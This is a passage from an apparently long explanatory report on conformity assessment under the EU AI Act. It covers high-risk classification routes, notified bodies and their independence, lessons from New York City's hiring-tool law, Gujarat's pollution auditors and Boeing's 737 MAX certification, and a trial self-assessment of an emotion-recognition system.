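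The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. They were published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the draft reads the four roles narrowly, and that a provider cannot escape classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) also notes that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exemption offers employers limited relief.

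The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before releasing the system, show it to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The amendment removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, which still names the condition the provider relies on. An outsider can see that a company has claimed the exemption, but has to persuade an authority to request the reasoning behind it.

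### The four routes and their dates

Article 43 then assigns a procedure based on why a system is high-risk. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses its own system. Annex VII contains the Act's own procedure for assessment by a notified body.

| Why the system is high-risk | Route | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric use in Annex III | Internal control or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
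| Use in any of the other seven areas of Annex III | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys or medical devices | The procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Product under a law in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft or machinery | The procedure in the product law only; legislators are to add AI requirements to that law | Depends on the product law |

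If a system belongs to a Section A product and also has a use listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants must use internal control, the simplest route, because employment is in Annex III and the profiling rule blocks the exemption. No notified body takes part, even if the tool rejects many people. The employer is the deployer, unless it has become the provider in one of the ways described above.

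Remote face identification compares people's faces with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Because it is a biometric use, its assessment route depends on standards. The one standard cited so far covers only quality management, so providers will need an outside assessment unless standards for the system itself, or common specifications, arrive in time. Providers can choose any notified body, but if the police or immigration authorities are to use the system, a market surveillance authority does the assessment. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches the photograph in the passport is not in this category, because it verifies a claimed identity.

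The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, takes over responsibility for a required outside assessment when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model. A notified body carries out the assessment on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example is a component that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close and keeps learning from the movements it detects. This component is therefore high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act, and until July 2026 it would also have followed Article 43. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly.

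The machine's manufacturer still needs a notified body, because the Machinery Regulation requires one. Jacobs and colleagues list the manufacturer's three options under that regulation: an examination of the design followed by the manufacturer's own production control, verification of each machine, or assessment of a full quality system. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

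The last example is AI software that a company has written to a doctor's prescription to help diagnose a single patient. Under EU law, this is a custom-made device. If the same software were on general sale and a wrong diagnosis could kill, it would belong to the highest risk class and a notified body would have to assess it. The Medical Devices Regulation waives that assessment for custom-made devices, except implants in the highest class. The software therefore fails the second condition of the product pathway and is not high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) confirms that medical AI is high-risk on this pathway only if a notified body must assess the device.

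### Systems sold before the deadlines

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products. According to the amending law, they were postponed because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, one unit on the market is enough to exempt all units of the same type and model. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

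Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter less than it appears. But it gives providers a reason to release systems early and to describe later updates as minor.

### Gaps in the borrowed procedures

For products, the AI Act relies on procedures that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. To find out what this means in practice, Jacobs and colleagues built a table showing which of the available assessment procedures, or combinations of them, a manufacturer could choose for each product category in Section A.

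Each of the EU's standard modules was available for some product, but module H1, which closely resembles the AI Act's own outside assessment, appeared only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Many of the other procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system.

For example, if a bicycle helmet has an AI system that triggers an airbag, a notified body examines the helmet's design but not its production, as with an ordinary helmet. Under the original AI Act, the notified body would also have examined the AI system's technical documentation, but nobody outside the company would have checked how the company handled updates or complaints. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this makes the assessment inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because a single examination cannot show what such a system will do later.

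The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment would have added an assessment of the quality management system and dropped the sentence requiring a check of the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem. A boat builder that chose the module based on full quality assurance could have had its procedures audited without any outside body examining the AI system on board.

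The adopted Article 43(3) requires assessment of the quality management system and applies the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation, testing and later surveillance. This resolves the objection to the proposal and the older objection to the original Act. It does not resolve them for machinery, which is now in Section B, where the outcome depends on how the Commission writes the new requirements. Those requirements have to reflect the AI Act's article on quality management.

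Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues considered whether Article 6, read literally, excludes these products from the high-risk class, because an outside assessment is not strictly required. They argued against this reading because Article 43 contains a rule for high-risk products whose manufacturers can opt out in this way, and that rule would otherwise have no purpose.

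The adopted text supports their view. A toy with an AI safety component can be high-risk, and its manufacturer can still avoid using a notified body only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. It is less clear who then assesses the quality management system, because the parts of Annex VII that apply under Article 43(3) are written for cases where a notified body is involved.

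Two of their criticisms still stand. The amendment added no fallback for custom-made medical devices. Sending every such device to a notified body might be impractical when each one serves a single patient, but under the current rules, devices exempt from that assessment are also exempt from the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Legislators could restore those requirements and let manufacturers assess their own compliance.

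The other criticism is that a product's risk class usually doesn't reflect the risk that AI adds. If a product law has never required outside assessment because older versions of the product were fairly harmless, a new version with an unpredictable AI safety component also stays outside the high-risk class. The Machinery Regulation avoids this problem for self-evolving components, but Jacobs and colleagues found no comparable rule in most of the other product laws.

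### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the Act relies on self-assessment by the provider. One argument for this is that the provider knows the system best. It has the code, the data and the engineers who made the design choices, and it can repeat its tests with every update. A notified body has to learn the system from documents, at the provider's expense, and may delay a release that fixes a known fault.

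The preamble to the AI Act adds that existing certifiers are experienced in product safety, where the risks are different, and describes limiting outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. Without agreed thresholds for accuracy or fairness, a notified body would also have to substitute its own judgement for the provider's. Self-assessment also helps accountability, because a provider that signs alone cannot shift the blame to an outside assessor.

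The opposing case starts from incentives. A provider that has spent two years on a recruitment tool has every reason to accept a borderline result, and under internal control nobody outside the company sees the result before release. An authority can ask for the file later, but it needs a reason to ask. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control also involves only one check of the quality management system, while a notified body has to keep returning. (Their employer, Germany's accreditation body, would probably have more to do if more systems needed outside assessment.)

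The need for outside assessment also depends on how easily harm is noticed. When machinery or a lift injures someone, the person knows it and an investigation usually follows, which can expose a poor assessment. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that a tool ranked her low, let alone that it ranks women low in general, so errors in recruitment may go unnoticed for years. By this reasoning, the Act requires outside assessment in some of the areas that need it least.

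Internal control is defensible while standards are missing and few bodies are competent to assess AI. It will be harder to defend once standards and enough competent bodies exist, especially for systems whose victims cannot see the harm. But an outside assessor can only examine systems that somebody has recognised as covered by the law, and New York City's experience shows how much can go wrong in deciding which systems are covered.

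### How self-classification failed in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool unless it has ensured that a bias audit was done and has provided the required notices. An independent auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and the employer publishes a summary of the audit. On paper, these requirements are stricter than the AI Act's internal control.

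However, the employer decides whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the department limited this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or able to override other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can conclude that it needs no audit. Applicants and officials cannot see the weights, and in practice managers may give the score more than its official weight.

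For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing acted lawfully.

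Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates that met the 80% rule of thumb for comparing groups. The tools may have selected groups at similar rates, but an employer with a worse result could also reconsider whether its tool was covered and not publish the audit. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about undisclosed tools.

The state's chief auditor, Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, across 32 companies, the department found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted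 by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better complaint handling and more active checks should catch employers that clearly use a covered tool and post nothing. They would not resolve the case of the employer with the 60/40 formula, because that case depends on the definition.

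The AI Act is better protected against this problem in some respects. Its classification depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose, and an employer cannot remove a ranking tool from the high-risk class by giving its score less weight. A provider that claims the exemption must register, so authorities have a list of companies to question.

The list will omit any provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III altogether. A company that sells "candidate engagement scores" and maintains that they have nothing to do with selection does not claim an exemption or register. To find it, an authority would have to check how employers use the scores, and New York's department did this kind of checking poorly.

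## Appointing an assessor who is competent and independent

New York City's law requires an independent auditor, but the city does not license auditors, and employers can choose their own. The AI Act is stricter, since an outside assessor, called a notified body, needs a member state's approval before it can work under the Act and must keep meeting conditions on competence and independence. The Act is less strict about financial ties, because the provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

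### From accreditation to notification

A testing company that wants to assess face identification systems usually starts by getting accredited. The national accreditation body reads the company's procedures, interviews its staff and watches them at work. If the results are good enough, it issues a certificate covering a defined kind of assessment.

The company then applies for designation to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. The European Commission's *Article 28* requires every member state to have at least one such authority to assess, designate and monitor applicants. Accreditation is the usual proof of competence, but a company without an accreditation certificate can submit other documents if they allow the authority to verify that it meets the Act's requirements (Springlex, 2024).

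The last step is notification. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* describes this as the official message to the Commission and the other member states that an authority has verified and designated an assessor. The Commission and member states have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited, and two months if the assessor relied on other documents. If nobody objects, the assessor becomes a notified body and can work for providers across the EU.

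According to AI Act Law's *Annex XIV*, an assessor may work only on the types of AI system in its designation. The July 2026 amendment lists these types by code in a new annex. An assessor designated only for emotion recognition, for example, cannot assess face identification. The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the assessor no longer meets the requirements, and the Commission can investigate an assessor whose competence is in doubt.

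### What each accreditation standard covers

"Accredited" means little until one knows for what. Accreditation bodies use different international standards for different kinds of assessor, and three of them matter most for the AI Act:

| Standard | What it qualifies a body to do | Main limit for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify products, processes and services | The accreditation must specifically cover AI |
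| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audit and certify management systems | No competence to judge the technical system |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspect products or installations | No competence to assess a quality management system |

A body accredited only under 17021-1 can check that a provider of face identification has a procedure for comparing error rates between groups, but it is not qualified to judge whether the provider chose a suitable test or whether the system performed well enough. An inspection body, by contrast, can examine the system but not the organisation that will keep updating it.

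The outside assessment in Annex VII covers both the provider's quality management system (QMS) and the AI system's technical documentation. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, therefore prefers the 17065 standard for it. Jacobs and colleagues quote its reasoning that Annex VII is "more than just a QMS audit" and that examining technical documentation belongs to product certification. This expert advice does not bind member states, which can choose another standard.

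When a notified body approves a manufacturer's full quality system under a product law, the association often prefers 17021-1. The association adds clauses from 17020 that require the auditors to know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. Jacobs and colleagues consider the combination adequate, and found no case in which the choice of standard would leave a high-risk system without a competent assessor.

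ISO/IEC 17065 is a general standard. Bodies that certify organic food also use it, so accreditation to it does not by itself show that anyone on the staff can interpret an AI model's test results.

### What Article 31 requires

Article 31 sets the conditions for notified bodies. The ones on independence, expertise and insurance are:

- The body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other company with an economic interest in the system.
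- The body, its top managers and its assessors must not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must not do anything else that could compromise their judgement, and the article specifically mentions consultancy.
- The body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, the data behind them and the Act's requirements. If it hires outside experts, its own staff must be able to evaluate their work.
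- It must have appropriate liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself.

The article sets no minimum for the insurance, and who pays when an assessor makes a mistake is a separate question of liability law.

The staffing rule may be the hardest to meet. AI developers compete for the same specialists and usually pay more. RAPS, an association for people who work on medical product regulation, reports that notified bodies for medical devices worry about the cost of employing these specialists. The notified bodies argue that very detailed qualification rules would require large staffs, and question how much detail safety requires. They have an interest in less demanding rules, but if no assessor could afford to meet a requirement, providers would have no assessor to apply to.

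Article 31 forbids an assessor to advise a provider and then judge the result, but it does not forbid the assessor to depend on that provider's fees. The EU's general template for product laws includes a sentence requiring that assessors' pay not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. Article 31 requires procedures to protect impartiality but does not repeat that sentence.

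### How many notified bodies there are

By late 2026 there were probably very few notified bodies under the AI Act, and possibly none, but companies had started to obtain accreditation. The German testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later the British certification company BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for biometric systems.

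DEKRA described itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, but its announcement does not mention designation or notification. Accreditation alone would not let it carry out assessments that the AI Act reserves for notified bodies.

The rules on notification have applied since August 2025, but Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation to begin perhaps in early 2027, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt implementing rules. Team-NB made this forecast, which mainly concerned medical AI, before the amendment became law. It warned that less than two years would remain for authorities to designate assessors and for assessors to examine products, with a bottleneck towards the end. The European Commission plans guidelines on the competences assessors need and how authorities should designate them.

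### The single application

Many companies that could assess AI are already notified bodies for lifts, toys or medical devices. Without a simpler procedure, each would have to prove its independence and organisation again to assess AI. The amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, introduced a single application for bodies that work under the product laws in Section A of Annex I.

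An assessor seeking designation under both a product law and the AI Act sends one application to the authority responsible for the product law and goes through one assessment. An assessor that works under several of these product laws applies only once for the AI Act, and that designation is valid for all of them. Authorities must avoid unnecessary duplication but still make sure that the assessor meets the AI Act's requirements. Even with the change to the AI Act, the single application is available only where the product law itself provides for such a procedure.

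Before they are designated under the AI Act, existing notified bodies may assess AI in the products they cover if an authority has already checked their independence, professional competence, expertise in AI and compliance with the ban on consultancy. They then have to apply for designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products take effect.

Allowing a body that is already designated to use a single application makes sense, because a body that has assessed infusion pumps for twenty years knows a great deal about what can go wrong with them. It probably knows less about training data. If authorities treat the earlier designation as sufficient evidence of AI expertise, they will appoint assessors quickly without establishing that those assessors can evaluate AI systems.

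### When the assessed company pays

Because providers choose and pay the notified body that assesses them, a body may lose clients by refusing certificates and attract them by being easy to satisfy. Other countries and industries have had this problem for decades. Defenders of the arrangement point out that taxpayers do not have to fund the assessment, that providers can choose an assessor who understands their technology, and that a body with a poor reputation will lose business or its designation.

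The reputation argument depends on someone noticing poor work, which rejected job applicants, for example, can rarely do. A provider that mainly needs permission to sell may also prefer an assessor with lower standards.

The AI Act limits how far a provider can shop around for a lenient notified body. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must inform one another of refusals. But before applying, a provider can still ask bodies about their prices and expectations and choose the one that sounds most accommodating.

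### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effect of these incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Many industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

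Together with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the existing system. For the others they changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
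- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the existing system, suspiciously many readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied.

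Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations and could now see them.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. Lack of skill is therefore unlikely to explain the less truthful reports, since the same firms could measure pollution correctly when they had a reason to. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the state's audit scheme.

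The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers made all the changes together, so nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks. An engineer can remeasure the particulates in a chimney and get a fairly clear answer, while two competent assessors may disagree in good faith about whether recruiters can oversee a ranking tool. Notified bodies also face accreditation reviews that may be stricter than the supervision in Gujarat. But Gujarat's auditors needed official approval too, and they still filed dishonest reports.

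### The manufacturer's own staff as certifiers at Boeing

Assessors were less independent in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, where the people certifying the aircraft worked for its manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and US law lets it delegate much of the work. A unit of Boeing employees checked designs and approved them on the FAA's behalf. They had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

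The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

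The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the increase in the software's power. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in 2020, described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

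The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An outside assessor might also have missed the danger if Boeing had withheld the same documents, but someone who does not work for the manufacturer can ask awkward questions without hurting their chances of promotion.

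The US Congress continued to let the FAA delegate certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers, but tried to protect those employees. A law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the members of the company units that do this work, and forbids companies to interfere with their work for the agency. Congress probably had little choice but to keep delegation, since the engineers who understood the aircraft best were at Boeing.

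EU product law has a milder version of this arrangement. Some modules let a manufacturer use an accredited in-house body for certain product checks, but that body must be separate from the people who design and make the product, and it cannot replace a notified body where the law requires one. Under the AI Act's internal control, the provider's staff assess the system with no duty to represent a regulator. Boeing's representatives had a regulator they could report to, although some did not do so.

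### Which remedies would work for AI

Random assignment addresses the conflict most directly, because an assessor can no longer win the client's next contract by being lenient. It requires enough assessors who can do the same work. If there were ten notified bodies for emotion recognition, a provider would have a 10% chance of getting the same one again, but with two the chance would be 50%. Random assignment would also prevent providers from choosing a specialist. An authority could limit the draw to bodies with the right expertise, but for unusual systems there might be only one.

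Paying assessors from a common pool does little for their independence if providers still choose them, because assessors then have the same reason to please the provider. If assessors are assigned independently, a pool also prevents disputes over fees. Someone has to set the fee, and if it is too low, assessors will do less testing.

Back-checks test whether the assessor's results are right. For an AI system, an authority could rerun a sample of the tests on the same version, or give the documentation to another notified body without revealing the original conclusion. If it rechecked 20% of reports at random, an assessor with one false report would have a 20% chance of having it rechecked, and an assessor with three would have a 49% chance of having at least one rechecked. This may be enough to deter false reports if the penalty is loss of designation. Back-checks work less well where the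 requirement is vague, because the authority cannot easily distinguish a false report from a defensible judgement.

Rotation is easier to introduce. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. This limits personal loyalty and brings in someone who may question what a predecessor accepted. But the new auditor works for the same notified body, which still wants to keep the client. Making the provider change to a different body would go further, but the accumulated knowledge of the system would be lost. The AI Act doesn't require providers to change bodies or bodies to rotate auditors.

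If only one of these could be added to the AI Act soon, back-checks would probably be the best choice. They need no large pool of assessors and leave providers free to choose a specialist. They would also give authorities more direct evidence than accreditation does about which notified bodies to trust.

### Assessment on the Commission's behalf

The amendment's rule in Article 75(1e), under which notified bodies assess some systems on the Commission's behalf, is a partial remedy. It covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Few products will qualify, because the Act seldom requires an outside assessment for such systems.

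The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the task immediately if the body's work is inadequate. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who checks the assessor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual assessment under Annex VII | Provider | Provider, directly | Authorities monitor the body, with no routine repeat of its tests |
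| Article 75(1e) | Commission | Provider, directly | Commission, which can withdraw the task |
| Gujarat, existing system | Plant | Plant, directly | State regulator, with no systematic repeat measurements |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random draw | Central pool | Engineers, who repeated a random sample |
| 737 MAX certification | Boeing, for its own unit | Boeing, through salaries | FAA |

Preventing the provider from choosing its assessor probably matters more than changing who pays. An assessor that wants more work under Article 75(1e) has to satisfy the Commission. But the article does not require random selection or provide for back-checks. The notified body may also hope for other certification work from the same company, which Article 31 does not forbid. A large technology company might buy dozens of certificates a year for security, products and management systems, and a notified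 body could hesitate to upset such a client over one assessment.

Direct payment also lets the provider dispute the invoice of an assessor that has just found a serious fault. The Commission could avoid this by collecting the money and paying the assessor itself. This would require some extra administration, but the amendment already has providers apply to the Commission and allows fees for the assessment.

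### Signs of a weak assessor

A customer or journalist can check for several warning signs without technical training. Each is a reason to ask more questions, though none proves that an assessment is poor.

- The assessor claims to work under the AI Act but is missing from the official list. According to the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission gives each notified body an identification number and keeps a public, updated list.
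- Its accreditation or designation covers something else. A certificate from a management-system auditor is weak evidence that a face identification system is accurate.
- It sells advice, templates or staff training to the companies it certifies, or a sister company does.
- It promises a result or a very short deadline before it has seen the system, or charges less if the client fails.
- It cannot say how often it has refused, suspended or withdrawn a certificate. A body that has never done so may have excellent clients, but that becomes less likely as their number grows.
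- One client provides a large share of its income.
- Its reports do not identify the version tested, the methods used or the people responsible for the decision.
- Its clients' results are repeatedly just good enough to pass, as the pollution readings were in Gujarat.

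## Gathering evidence through documents, tests and audits

Every assessment under the AI Act starts from a file of documents that the provider writes before the system goes on sale. Notified bodies read it, and so do the provider's own staff when they assess the system themselves. The Act describes the contents of the file in detail but gives little guidance on how much testing is enough.

### The technical file

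The Act's name for the file is technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which for a tool that ranks job applicants would include:

- what the tool is for, which version the file covers and what instructions employers receive;
- how the provider built it, including any model bought from another company, the main design choices and the trade-offs between requirements;
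- where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned it;
- how the provider tested the tool, on what data and with what results, including possible discriminatory effects;
- how accurate the tool is overall and for particular groups, and what could go wrong;
- how recruiters can oversee it;
- how the provider manages risks and cybersecurity, and how it will monitor the tool after release.

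The provider also has to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. This one-line requirement is easy to overlook, but it can expose a misleading score. For example, if only 5% of applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate.

A provider that follows harmonised standards can list them in the file. Otherwise it has to describe in detail how it met the requirements. The only standard cited so far covers quality management, so most providers would currently have a lot to describe. The July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form. According to the text on EUR-Lex, notified bodies must accept this form, but they can ask for more evidence if it leaves a question unanswered.

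The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) presents part of the assessment as questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider has drawn up technical documentation. Someone assessing a tool that ranks applicants could truthfully answer yes to both without learning whether it ranks them well. The guide's question about high-quality datasets takes more work to answer because the assessor has to look at the data.

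### Internal control and the notified body side by side

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out the provider's self-assessment procedure in only a few sentences, while the notified body's procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* is much longer.

| Step | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Provider begins when it chooses | Provider applies for assessment of its quality management system and of each system's technical documentation |
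| Quality management system | Provider verifies that it meets Article 17 | Body assesses it and gives a reasoned decision |
| Technical documentation | Provider examines it to judge whether the system meets the requirements | Body examines it, with full access to training, validation and test data where relevant |
| Further tests | No separate rule | Body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
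| The model itself | Provider already has it | Body gets access only as a last resort |
| Match between file and practice | Provider verifies that development and monitoring are consistent with the file | Body can visit the premises and audits the provider periodically |
| Result | No separate decision document | Certificate, or a refusal with detailed reasons |

Annex VI does not require the provider to write down a decision. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, writes in its *Conformity assessment guideline* that the assessment counts as carried out and passed once the provider has completed the three checks. AESIA presumably means checks that found no faults, but the wording shows how easily internal control can become just confirming that documents exist. ISO and IEC treat the decision as the defining activity of an assessment, yet under internal control no one has to state in writing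 that the system conforms until the signed declaration.

AESIA gives stricter practical advice, telling providers to record how they evaluated each requirement, run trials or tests where reading documents is not enough, and have qualified staff who know the system do the final check. Annex VI does not require those staff to be independent of the team that built the system.

A notified body that refuses a certificate because of the training data must explain what was wrong with the data. The provider then has to retrain the system before it can apply again. Retraining could take months, so providers have good reason to settle doubts about data early.

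Notified bodies will also need to agree on what counts as sufficient evidence. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that specifies types of evidence for each requirement and divides the work between provider and assessor. Until the standard is finished, two bodies could ask the same provider for quite different tests.

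### Which decisions carry a name

Accountability for an individual decision depends on whether someone can later find out who made it. The documents differ in this respect:

| Decision | Where the provider or assessor records it | Does the Act require a name? |
|---|---|---|
| These tests produced these results | Test reports | Yes, the responsible persons date and sign them |
| This trade-off between requirements is justified | Technical documentation | No |
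| The remaining risks are acceptable | Risk management records | No |
| This manager or team is responsible for this task | Accountability framework in the quality management system | Responsibilities only, so job titles may be enough |
| The system conforms | Declaration of conformity | Yes, with function and signature |
| The notified body approves the documentation | Certificate and reasoned decision | The provider's name, but no individual assessor's |

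The rule on the declaration is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*, and the accountability framework comes from the European Commission's *Article 17*.

Suppose a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants over 50 far too often. The test report names the engineer who measured the error rates, and the declaration names the director who signed it, but someone else may have decided that a higher error rate for older applicants was acceptable. The provider has to describe such a trade-off in the file, but an authority might have to work out from job titles and old emails who approved it.

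A provider could add the approver's name and the date to each entry about a trade-off or an accepted risk. Some employees might then write less candidly for fear of becoming scapegoats. But the engineer who signs the test report already takes that risk, and it seems unfair to spare the manager who decided what to do with the results.

### A trial assessment of emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took one system through a full cycle of assessment and repair. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which software detects emotion in the viewer's face through a webcam and changes the plot of a film accordingly. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This detailed questionnaire covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and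 data protection, but they had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt it as closely as they could. The rebuilt version classified images as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and was right for 54% of them. The documentation had reported little besides accuracy. When the researchers tested the rebuilt version, its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options. The images had no information on gender, race or age, so nobody could have compared results across these groups.

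The researchers then built a larger model, added another set of images and labelled all the images by group.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women / men | Not measured | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.61% |

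The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so they give only an approximate measure of the improvement. Higher confidence is also not always better. If the improved version's accuracy and confidence figures describe the same images, its confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy.

The improved version passed on both reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, and Autischer and colleagues judged the differences between groups acceptable. That judgment is generous, because the system is wrong more than half the time for people aged 70 and over. They recorded this as a known limitation, explaining that they had found no more images of older people and that older people are not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. A misread face might lead care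 home staff to ignore a frightened resident, whereas in the installation it changes a film.

The result fell short of legal conformity for several reasons:

- The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.
- The researchers did not examine the other four dimensions in the catalogue.
- Legal conformity also requires a quality management system, a plan for monitoring after release, and a formal assessment that leads to a declaration.
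- Emotion recognition is a biometric use, which needs a notified body while standards and common specifications for the system itself are missing.

Autischer and colleagues still found the exercise useful, because it exposed faults while they could fix them and produced much of the documentation. Their experience also supports the rule allowing notified bodies to run their own tests. An assessor who had read only the original documentation would have seen an accuracy figure and no sign that the system performed close to chance.

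### How many failure-free trials are enough

Some failures are so serious that even a low rate is too high. For example, an AI system that sorts emergency calls might give a heart attack the lowest priority. Suppose the provider wants to show that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 heart attack calls, and it runs n trials and sees no failures.

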